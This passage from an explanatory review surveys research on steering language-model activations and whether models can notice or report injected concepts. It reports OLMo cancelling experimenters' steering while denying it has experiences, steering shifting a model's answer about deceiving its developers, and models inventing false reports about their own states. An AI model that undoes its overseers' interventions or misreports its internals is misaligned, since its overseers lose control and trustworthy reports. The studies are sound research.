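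Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down. If the label described what the feature does, turning it up should have produced at least as many disclaimers as before. At +500, when asked whether it was sentient, the model denied being self-reflective but described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspective writing rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

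A fall in disclaimers might mean that the model had changed its voice, or only that it could no longer write a full sentence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call it a mode switch if the curve reverses direction while the text is still coherent at the turning point. Two other Qwen features show why both conditions matter. They measured how often answers used words such as "consciousness" and "reality":

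| Feature | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 | Loops or garble at +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% | 5.6% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 88.9% |

The art feature's effect rises almost steadily with steering strength. The metaphysics feature's effect rises and then falls, which looks like a switch, but at +1,000 the philosophical words disappear along with almost everything else in the answers. The disclaimer feature's effect is between a real switch and a breakdown. A new voice appears at +500, but most answers in that voice repeat phrases, so only a minority are fully coherent.

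A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner result. This test used three introspective prompts, with 36 answers at each coefficient. An answer counted as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences contained at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of them than words like "I" or "my".

| Gemma coefficient | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
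| Answers with a disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Answers in a "we" voice | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At −200, a typical answer begins, "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'", and the wording is about as varied as in unsteered text. At −400 and +400, the wording is very repetitive. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures show that all 36 answers at −200 use the "we" voice and 22 of them still contain a disclaimer, so the voice replaces the disclaimer less consistently than their description suggests.

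There is no good reason to think either new voice is the model's true one. At +500, Qwen's contemplative voice appears even in answers to requests for a soup recipe or help with a flat tyre, which would be unlikely if it expressed a hidden view of the self. In two separate runs, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same 12 answers written at +500, including some to requests like these, and asked what concept they represented. Both times it described an introspective framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic".

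Results from Llama 3.1 8B give another reason for doubt. When the researchers steered a feature for AI capabilities, disclaimers fell from 38.3% of answers to 0% at −10 and 13.3% at +10. Asked what question fascinates it, the model called itself "very boring" when steered down and wrote that it could "process vast amounts of information" when steered up. These two self-descriptions have almost nothing in common, so at most one of them could be what the disclaimers were hiding.

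The unsteered self-reports are not obviously the true ones either. Qwen seems to have acquired its philosophical vocabulary, including "consciousness" and related words, largely in its later training. "Philosophy", for instance, appeared in 34% of its answers to introspective questions but in under 9% of those from the version without that training. The two versions received differently formatted prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

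Steering with a vector unrelated to the self can also change a self-report. In one case, steering formality changed a model's answer about deceiving its developers. A model's intentions seem unlikely to depend on how formally it speaks. More plausibly, a formal register makes some stock answers more likely. Someone who saw only the two answers could easily conclude that steering had uncovered a hidden intention.

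### Ratings from 0 to 9

Numerical self-ratings are easier to compare across steering coefficients than the voice a model writes in. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The model answered at each turn of 40 conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning, and never saw its earlier ratings.

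The printed ratings hardly varied, with an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 different numbers per concept. So Martorell read the probabilities of all ten digits and calculated an expected rating:

expected rating = sum of (digit × probability of that digit)

Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 70% and "8" a probability of 30%, so its expected rating is 7.3. If steering shifts the split to 55% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.45, but a researcher who records only the most likely digit gets a 7 both times.

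For each concept, Martorell built a vector from answers that the model had written under opposite instructions, for example to be happy or to be sad. He then steered with coefficients of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, divided over five layers. All four ratings rose steadily with the coefficient. From one end of the range to the other, the fitted slopes amount to these changes:

| Rating | Change from −4 to +4 |
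|---|---|
| Focus | 3.2 points |
| Interest | 2.0 points |
| Happiness | 1.5 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.5 points |

Martorell takes this as evidence that the ratings depend causally on the matching internal state. The ratings do depend on the steered direction, but this could happen without the model first detecting its internal state. The happiness vector comes from text in which the model was told to sound happy, so adding it could directly make a high number more likely, much as stimulating "love" supplies the last word in Lindsey's example.

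Unsteered ratings provide a little evidence here, because steering cannot have influenced them. Martorell measured how far the model's activations lay along each vector before it received the question. This probe score correlated with the later rating, with coefficients from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Scores along random directions did not correlate significantly with the ratings.

A later version of the paper, covering eight models and 100 conversations, has less encouraging results. Steering moved the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, but the ratings followed the probes for other states as closely as the probe for the state being rated. If a happiness rating tracks interest as closely as it tracks happiness, it may reflect a broad difference in tone rather than happiness itself.

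The rating question also changes what it is meant to measure. In the median case, probe scores taken after the question were only a fifth as spread out as scores taken at the start of the next ordinary reply. Asking the model how happy it was, for example, made happiness-probe scores much more similar across conversations.

These curves contain little information about collapse. For the later version, Martorell tested the vectors on ordinary answers and replaced any coefficient that damaged the text. The final coefficients ran from 1 to 16 for the Llama models and from 60 to 3,000 for the Gemma models. A one-digit reply also can't loop or wander off topic. And because the expected rating uses only the ten digits, it would still look normal if strong steering had shifted most of the probability to other words. In Martorell's data, the digits held 99.9% of the probability on average. Studies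 that steer harder should report that share at every coefficient.

### When choices follow a state that the model denies

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering affects more than the words a model uses about itself. They made a vector for valence, which is how good or bad a state is, by subtracting the average activations for passages about distress, dread and similar states from the average for passages about contentment, relief and the like.

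In each conversation, the model visited two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Each time, it had to write a few sentences about its "present experience" there. The researchers steered the model during visits to one zone only, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. They set the largest dose for each model at the strongest level that still gave coherent text, and measured the choice in log-odds:

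preference = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

In OLMo 2 32B, more positive steering led to more positive descriptions, as rated by another model, and to a stronger preference for the steered zone. Some of this preference came from the descriptions alone. When the researchers reran the same text through the model without steering, the model's choice still varied with the original steering strength.

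To rule out the wording as an explanation, the researchers then had the model write all its descriptions unsteered and applied the vector only while it reread the passages about one zone. The visible text was the same at every dose, and only the stored keys and values differed. The preference still rose with the dose, while random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B.

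This is better evidence than a self-report that steering changed something besides the next few words. But what changed may not be a feeling of the model's own. In another version of the experiment, the passages described visits by a person named Maya. Steering during her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a property of the place.

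OLMo also had a tool that cancelled the steering, but it was not told what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns at the full negative dose and 21% at half that dose. The rate was 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions. In one transcript, it wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences" in the same turn that it removed the negative steering.

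A model's denial can therefore stay the same while its behaviour changes with steering strength. The denial may still be true. In this experiment the model could read its own steered replies, and it may have cancelled the steering because it disliked the gloomy text or judged it unhelpful. One transcript also can't show how often the denial and the cancellation occur together.

The zone experiment suggests a control for Berg and colleagues' experiment. Their model wrote a passage about its own focusing before they asked whether it was conscious. If steering the features changed that passage, its words alone might have made the model more likely to answer "yes". Giving the model the same passage with steering off, and then asking the question, would show how much of the effect came from the text.

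### Did steering remove a habit or supply an answer?

When a self-report changes at a moderate coefficient, steering may have weakened a trained habit, revealing the answer the model would have given without it, or the vector may have supplied the new answer. These two explanations predict different curves for how self-reports change with steering strength.

Suppose a model denies having feelings 90% of the time, claims to have them 2% of the time, and says it can't tell 8% of the time. Each unit of steering could either lower the logit of the denial by 1 or raise the logit of the claim by 1, leaving the other two logits unchanged.

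| Coefficient | Claims feelings, if steering weakens the denial | Claims feelings, if steering supplies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 6 | 20% | 89% |

If steering only weakens the denial, claims level off at 20%, because "can't tell" stays four times as likely as a claim. If steering promotes the claim directly, that ratio changes and the claim eventually becomes the most common answer. The two effects are hard to tell apart at a coefficient of 2, where distinguishing a claim rate of 9% from one of 13% would take roughly a thousand answers in each condition. A researcher who stops at the first visible change therefore can't tell which effect caused it.

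With only two possible answers, the curves for the two readings are identical at every coefficient. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so lowering "no" by 1 has the same effect as raising "yes" by 1. The yes-or-no question in the consciousness experiment therefore can't distinguish the two readings, even with more coefficients or seeds. Offering "I can't tell" as a third answer would help.

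The readings also differ in what the new answers should contain. If steering removes a habit, the answers should be similar whichever vector removed it, and the model's behavior on unrelated tasks should not change. If steering supplies content, the answers should vary with the vector, and the content should also appear in answers about other subjects. Qwen's contemplative recipes and Llama's two opposite self-descriptions both look like content supplied by steering.

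Steering also seems to have added Gemma's "we" voice rather than revealed it. If the disclaimer had been suppressing this voice, the voice should have appeared mainly in answers that had lost the disclaimer. But at a steering strength of −100, 31 of the 36 answers used the "we" voice and only 8 had lost the disclaimer, so at least 23 had both.

Steering may change more than wording in the ratings and the zones. The ratings move in opposite directions depending on the sign of the coefficient, which is hard to explain if steering only removes one habit, and the choices vary with steering strength even when the text does not. Steering may have put the model into a different working state, which then affects what it reports and does. If so, a report of happiness could be accurate about the steered model but reveal nothing about its state before steering.

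## At what strength can a model notice that it has been steered?

In concept injection, the experimenter chooses which concept to add to the model's activations and so knows what the model should report. If the injection is too weak, the model usually says it notices nothing. If it is too strong, the model talks about the concept without noticing anything unusual. Reports are most accurate at intermediate strengths, but even then Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named only about one injected concept in five.

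### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered.

The vectors came from 50 words, including "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy". Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through the model, with 50 trials for each combination. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to meet four criteria:

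- The model says that it notices an injected thought.
- It names the right concept, or one closely related to it.
- It reports noticing the thought before it mentions the concept.
- The answer is coherent.

The third criterion excludes cases where a steered model starts writing about oceans, reads its own words, and infers from them that someone injected "ocean".

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at a strength of 2 and about as often at a strength of 4. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought.

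These figures come from small samples. Ten successes in 50 trials (20%) are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%, and no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also picked the best of many combinations of layer and strength, which tends to inflate the success rate.

### From denial to garbled text

At low strengths, the model typically reports that it detects nothing, but the injected concept sometimes affects its answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

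The best strength depends on the concept, and some concepts go unnoticed at strengths that are sufficient for others.

At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's response. Injecting "dust" made the model describe "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it were not an AI. With "poetry", it wrote about poetry instead of answering the question. At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

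This order makes sense because a longer added vector reduces the relative influence of the rest of the activation, including the information about the question. The model can stop responding to the question while it can still write a sentence. The remark about vegetables is short and grammatical, so a test for loops would not flag it.

At strengths 2 and 4, the model can still read its input. In a separate test, Lindsey injected a concept only while the model read an unrelated sentence. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often repeat the sentence word for word when asked, and name the injected concept when asked what word it was thinking about.

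The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection at strength 2 raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had noticed the injected concept. A model may need a stronger injection to notice the concept when the prompt doesn't tell it what to look for.

### Why a random vector is harder to notice

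Opus 4.1 notices concept vectors more often than random vectors of the same length, so it must be detecting more than the size of the disturbance. It reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 out of 100. The 20% success rate for concept vectors counts only trials in which the model also named the concept, so the gap in detection alone is probably wider than the gap between 9% and 20%.

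Random vectors are harder to notice, probably because they point only slightly along any direction the model uses. Reversed concept vectors have no obvious meaning either, but at strength 4 they were about as noticeable as the originals. A reversed vector lies on the same line through activation space as the original, so the model may be sensitive to unusual activity in either direction along certain lines.

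### Some concepts are noticed nearly always and others never

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* extends the experiment to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials per concept. Macar and colleagues chose a strength of 4 at layer 37 because that setting most often led the model to both notice the concept and name it correctly.

On average, Gemma detected 38.2% of injections, but few concepts were close to that average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 concepts never. It detected "garlic" 100% of the time and "chocolate" 99%, but never "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". Vector length does not explain the difference. A concept can also affect an answer without the model reporting it. When "irony" was injected, Gemma denied detecting anything and then compared its situation to a philosophical joke.

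To find out what separates these concepts, Macar and colleagues traced the computation through the later layers. They found two kinds of features:

- **Evidence carriers** are mostly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as the strength rises. Different concepts activate different carriers. "Granite", for example, activates one associated with geological terms.
- **Gates** are in later layers and push the model to answer "No". They are most active when nothing has been injected.

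When the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model stops defaulting to "No" and can report an injection. This explains why detection needs a minimum strength, and why that strength differs between concepts. If a concept's carriers suppress the gates only weakly, the model will keep answering "No" at a strength high enough for it to detect another concept.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they kept the injection but reset the strongest gates to their values in an ordinary run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from steered runs into runs with no injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. So the gates have a large effect but don't explain all of the behaviour. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing a small set of them changed detection only modestly.

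Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a similar process in two other models. For trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B coherently denied an injection, they calculated what each model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell in the late layers. An injection that is too weak to change a model's answer can therefore still register inside the model.

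The default "No" seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after the stage that trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The absence of false alarms also depends on how the trials are numbered. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found no false alarms, but some higher numbers reliably caused them. In "Trial 30", for example, Gemma tended to report a thought about apples.

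### Removing refusal makes the model easier to break

Removing Gemma's refusal direction made it report far more injections. It also raised, from 4.6% to 24.1%, the share of trials in which Gemma both noticed the injection and correctly named the concept. Macar and colleagues measured this at a strength of 2, half the strength that worked best for the original model, because the altered model began to lose coherence at higher strengths.

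The edit therefore made injections both easier to notice and more damaging, even though the researchers had used 500 rounds of automated tuning to find an edit that reduced refusals while keeping the text coherent. A researcher who removes a model's trained denials and then steers it at the old strength may get garbled answers and wrongly conclude that the edit destroyed the model's ability to report injections.

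Removing refusal also improved detection in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, by different amounts. In OLMo, the gain at strength 2 was negligible on average, and the largest gain, 14.6 percentage points, came at strength 8. Removing a random direction of matched size generally did not help.

### Conflicting results on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at strengths from 5 to 18. At lower strengths, the text was coherent but did not mention the concept, and at higher strengths, the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense, with no usable range in between.

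Lederman and Mahowald did find detection in the same model, at strengths of 7 to 10. Their results suggest that the main reason for the disagreement is the layer:

| | Failed replication | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | 84 of 126; also 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Strengths | 5, 10, 12, 15, 18 | 7 to 10, after filtering |
| Success requires | Noticing and naming | Reported separately |
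| Trials counted | All | Coherent answers only |
| Best result | 0% | 31.7% noticed, 12.9% named correctly, both at layer 30 |

The independent researcher chose layer 84 because it is two thirds of the way through the model, as Lindsey's best layer was in Claude. But Llama did best at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through. Lederman and Mahowald found that by layer 80, only 0.7% of coherent answers named the right concept. Only 80 of the 400 trials in the failed replication used a strength between 7 and 10. At a success rate of 0.7%, 80 trials would produce about half a success on average, so finding none is unsurprising.

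Other differences may have contributed. The two sets of vectors may have had different lengths, so the strengths may not be comparable. The independent researcher also ran a compressed version of the model to save money. They tested only two concepts, which is very few given that Gemma never detected 63 out of 500 concepts.

The independent researcher suspected that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's training. The results from Llama, Qwen and Gemma make this unlikely, at least for noticing an injection. Opus may still be better at both noticing and naming. The models are hard to compare directly because Lederman and Mahowald leave incoherent answers out of their rates, while Lindsey counts them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also found that, at many layers, steered models said "yes" about as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as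 when asked about themselves, though not at the layers and strengths they relied on most.

Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether steering has to continue while the model answers. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, it still detected about as many injections. But for injections in the middle and later layers, it named the right concept much less often. Researchers who only need to know whether a model notices an injection can therefore leave the answer unsteered, which removes one direct cause of garbled text.

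### Can a model tell how strong the injection is?

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the strength of injected concept vectors as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. They scaled each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the coefficient. The model chose the right category up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

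The 70% result is much weaker than it sounds because it comes from the best setting, layer 18 with a coefficient of 9, where the correct answer was always "moderate". A model that said "moderate" 70% of the time regardless of strength would get the same score. To show that it can tell strengths apart, the model would have to change its answers as the coefficient changed. Across all settings, only 18.3% of answers were correct, which is below chance, though incoherent answers also counted as wrong.

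The same paper reports that the model noticed and named 20% of injected concepts, matching Lindsey's figure for Claude. This rate also came from the best of many settings, and the average over all of them was 3.3%. A later version of the paper lists ten concepts, and if the first version used the same ten, the model noticed and named two of them at the best setting.

The later version includes a better test of whether the model can judge strength. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. In another test, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model did far better than chance on both tests, but only when the injection was in roughly the first six layers, and it failed by layer 15. In the first version, accuracy had instead risen sharply in later layers,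 which is another reason to distrust the 70% figure.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a simpler version with five sentences, they injected the disturbance at layer 2 and checked which sentence the model favoured at each later layer. It favoured the right one 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance. The later layers also gradually cancelled the disturbance, so a late injection leaves the model few layers in which to use it.

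These tests show that a model's answers can reflect the strength of an injection, but not that the model would notice an injection without being told, because the prompts already state or imply that one has happened. Comparing two injections is also easier than judging the strength of one, since a model may be able to tell which is stronger without knowing how strong either is.

### Training a model to notice

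Models get much better at detecting steering when they are trained to do it. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts with coefficients from 0.5 to 16, then tested them on 121 new concepts. It added each vector only at the last token of the prompt. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and correctly named the concept in 71.2%. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. None of the trained models gave false alarms on this test, but two detected only half of the injections or fewer.

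In Gemma 2 9B, detection was close to zero below a coefficient of 1 and above 90% by 2. Rivera and Africa predicted a sharp rise like this by treating detection as the problem of finding a signal in noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the concept vector, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt in each direction. The ratio is proportional to the coefficient α. It is larger when v points in a direction where activations vary little, because a change there stands out more.

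For example, suppose a detector responds when the signal is more than three standard deviations above normal, which happens by chance about once in 740 trials, and that a coefficient of 1 adds 2.5 standard deviations. The detector would catch 4% of injections at a coefficient of 0.5, 31% at 1 and 98% at 2. The signal grows steadily, but most of the rise in detection happens over a narrow range of coefficients.

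The trained detector only works for certain vectors. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts in other ways and gave them all the same length. When the new vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those used in training, Gemma detected about as many as before. When their cosine similarity to the training vectors was below 0.3, it detected at most 9% of them. It almost never detected random vectors, partly because it had been trained to reject them. A model trained to detect one kind of steering may therefore miss another kind that is just as strong.

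Macar and colleagues trained one extra vector and left it switched on in Gemma 3 27B. This raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms. The result suggests that the model could already detect many of the injections it failed to report.

As a side effect, Rivera and Africa's more extensive training lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on the MMLU exam from 73.9% to 51.1% and its score on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the size of the trained changes by a tenth kept detection intact and raised the mathematics score to 33.2%.

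Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, using coefficients from 4 to 32. On average, the original Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time, and the trained version 39.6%. This gap arose partly because the original models more often produced garbled or off-topic text under strong steering. At a coefficient of 32, 55% of answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were garbled or off-topic. The trained models stayed fluent but were less accurate than the originals, often giving the wrong answers that the steering favoured.

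### Models that correct themselves partway through an answer

A model may also show that it has noticed steering by stopping and starting again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with unrelated sparse-autoencoder features. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability but began describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

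Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers this way in fewer than 1% of trials. None of the 7,892 trials without steering had a restart.

To compare strengths across features, McKenzie and colleagues defined each feature's threshold as the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. Restarts were most common just below the threshold. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. But there were only about 226 answers at each strength, so the highest rate of successful correction, 1.0%, was about two answers. The data support a peak at intermediate strengths but are too sparse to locate it exactly.

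Much of this behaviour seems to come from the model reading its own text. An unsteered model given the start of an off-topic answer tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering on, it tried only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of the attempts succeeded. Most of these corrections would fail Lindsey's third criterion, because the model wrote about the concept before it objected. The lower rates under steering also show that steering makes a mistake harder for the model to catch, even when the evidence is in its own text.

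Reading its own text only partly explains how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues compared answers that followed a natural correction with answers that followed an equally long on-topic passage, under the same steering. The improvement over answers with no such passage was 2.1 times as large after a natural correction as after the on-topic passage. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic had a larger effect on how often it recovered, raising successful corrections from 3.8% of trials to 14.8%.

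## When does a steered model make things up about itself?

A model can make things up about itself at any steering strength, including zero. Qwen3-235B gave its most uniform false reports at settings where most of its answers were still coherent, so researchers can't avoid false reports just by keeping the strength well below the level that damages the text.

### Three kinds of invention

Sometimes the model names the wrong concept, such as an apple when the experimenter injected a different word.

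A steered model sometimes names the right concept but embellishes it. When Lindsey injected "constellations" at strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper were appearing "vividly" in its processing. Lindsey suspects that the prompt's wording encourages such details.

A model can also make false claims about its senses or identity, as when Opus 4.1 described a speck of dust or said that vegetables were good for it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured how such claims vary with steering strength in models that read images as well as text. They showed Gemma 3 27B a blank grey image, injected a concept while it answered, and asked what it saw, whether it had received an injected thought, and what the thought was. The model never claimed to see the injected object at a relative dose of 0.1, but it did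 so in 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4.

| Invention | Model | Strengths at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | Claude Opus 4, version trained to avoid refusals | 0 |
| Wrong concept | Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 |
| Wrong concept | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 |
| Embellishment | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 |
| False claim about senses | Gemma 3 27B, with images | Relative doses of 0.2 and 0.4 |
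| False claim about senses | Qwen3-235B | 5 and 6, the only strengths tested |
| False claim about senses or identity | Claude Opus 4.1 | High, with no figure given |

Only the false claims about senses and identity clearly become more common as the text nears collapse. In Gemma, doses of 0.4 and above could also disrupt the required answer format. But the embellishments appear at one of the two strengths where Opus 4.1 performs best.

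The made-up reports in the first row occur without steering. With nothing injected, this version of Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect a thought, most often about an apple or an elephant. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded their prompt, Gemma also reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although they had injected nothing. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

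### Why so many apples?

Lederman and Mahowald collected the largest set of wrong guesses. They injected 821 concepts into two models at many layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials with Qwen3-235B and 26,272 with Llama 3.1 405B. The percentages in this table cover coherent answers only:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
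| Noticed an injection, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Named the concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Named the concept, worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False alarms with nothing injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". The next most common was "dog", at 6%. "Apple" makes up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles.

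Wrong guesses of "apple" were most common at layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, where they made up more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses. Qwen also detected injections best at these early layers. In a later experiment at layer 35 and strength 6, Lederman and Mahowald graded 2,915 coherent answers. If these came from all five runs of the 821 concepts, about 71% of answers were coherent.

Steering seems to make "apple" a more likely guess, though nobody has yet explained how. Qwen's default preference for the word doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. Without steering, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% for "Pick a random word" and below 0.01% for "What word are you thinking of?" When Lederman and Mahowald used the injection prompt with nothing injected, the probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer. Llama gives "apple" only 0.01%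 even for "Name a word", yet "apple" is its most common wrong guess too.

Qwen's wrong guesses other than "apple" also lean towards ordinary, pleasant things. They averaged 4.06 on a five-point scale of concreteness, compared with 3.70 for the concepts the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the model had access to the injected content, even its wrong guesses should resemble it. But they told the grader to accept any related concept as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", and to mark a guess wrong only if it had no connection to the injected word. The wrong guesses were therefore bound to look mostly unrelated. The concentration on a single word is stronger evidence because the grading rule does not explain it.

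### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. The model then guesses the concept, and when it guesses correctly, this is because steering has made the word for that concept more likely. They ran three more experiments to test this account.

In the first, they gave the model a hint. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question about injected thoughts, and they replaced this with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." The hint would help a model that was guessing the concept much more than one that had already recognised it. At every layer, the hint helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, from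 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in noticing was 11.4 points. When nothing was injected, the hint caused no false alarms, so the models were not just reacting to odd text in the conversation.

The second is the experiment in which steering stopped before Qwen answered. This reduced correct naming but hardly affected noticing, which supports the idea that steering during the answer supplies the name. But correct naming clearly fell only for injections at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering made no significant difference. Qwen's correct names at those layers, which include the ones where it noticed injections best, must therefore have another source. One possibility is the keys and values stored while Qwen read the question under steering.

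The third experiment measured how far into the answer each guess appeared. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Often, the first token already showed whether the model would claim to notice anything. Lederman and Mahowald infer that Qwen detects early that something has happened, tends to output "apple" by default, and names the right concept only if the steering overcomes that default.

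Noticing an injected concept and naming it are similarly separate inside Gemma 3 27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it supply the concept. Resetting the gate features cut unprompted detection by about three quarters, but lowered the naming rate under this forced start only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model noticed injections most often when they were made in the middle layers, while its forced naming kept improving towards the late layers.

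A steered model that reports a new feeling could likewise be right that something has changed but wrong about what the change is. Its report would then be better evidence that something changed than that it has that particular feeling.

### Can a model name more than steering supplies?

The strongest evidence against a purely content-agnostic account comes from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. At a relative dose of 0.2, Gemma 3 27B gave the exact injected word as its thought, without also claiming to see the object, in 31.3% of trials. When the researchers applied the same steering but asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, the model gave the injected word in 3.3% of trials. If steering alone supplied the word, the two rates should have been much closer.

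The other controls are also good. Gemma raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, never reported a random vector of the same length, and never switched from "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. But asking for "the first word that comes to mind" may produce a stock answer that is hard to change, and asking about injected thoughts may make an odd answer more likely. A baseline that asked the model to guess a thought injected into some other system would separate these effects better.

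None of the five other models the researchers tested showed the same advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but gave the exact word in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% from steering alone. That pattern fits the content-agnostic account well.

Even Gemma's success depended on the order of the questions. When the prompt asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, correct naming fell to zero. The researchers then added a second vector, built to move the model from "no" towards "yes" on the injection question. Under this prompt, it raised correct naming to 38.7%, with one false alarm in 12 trials. Under the original prompt, the same vector at the same strength raised false alarms to 83%, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". Whether the vector recovers a suppressed answer or produces an invented one can therefore depend on the prompt.

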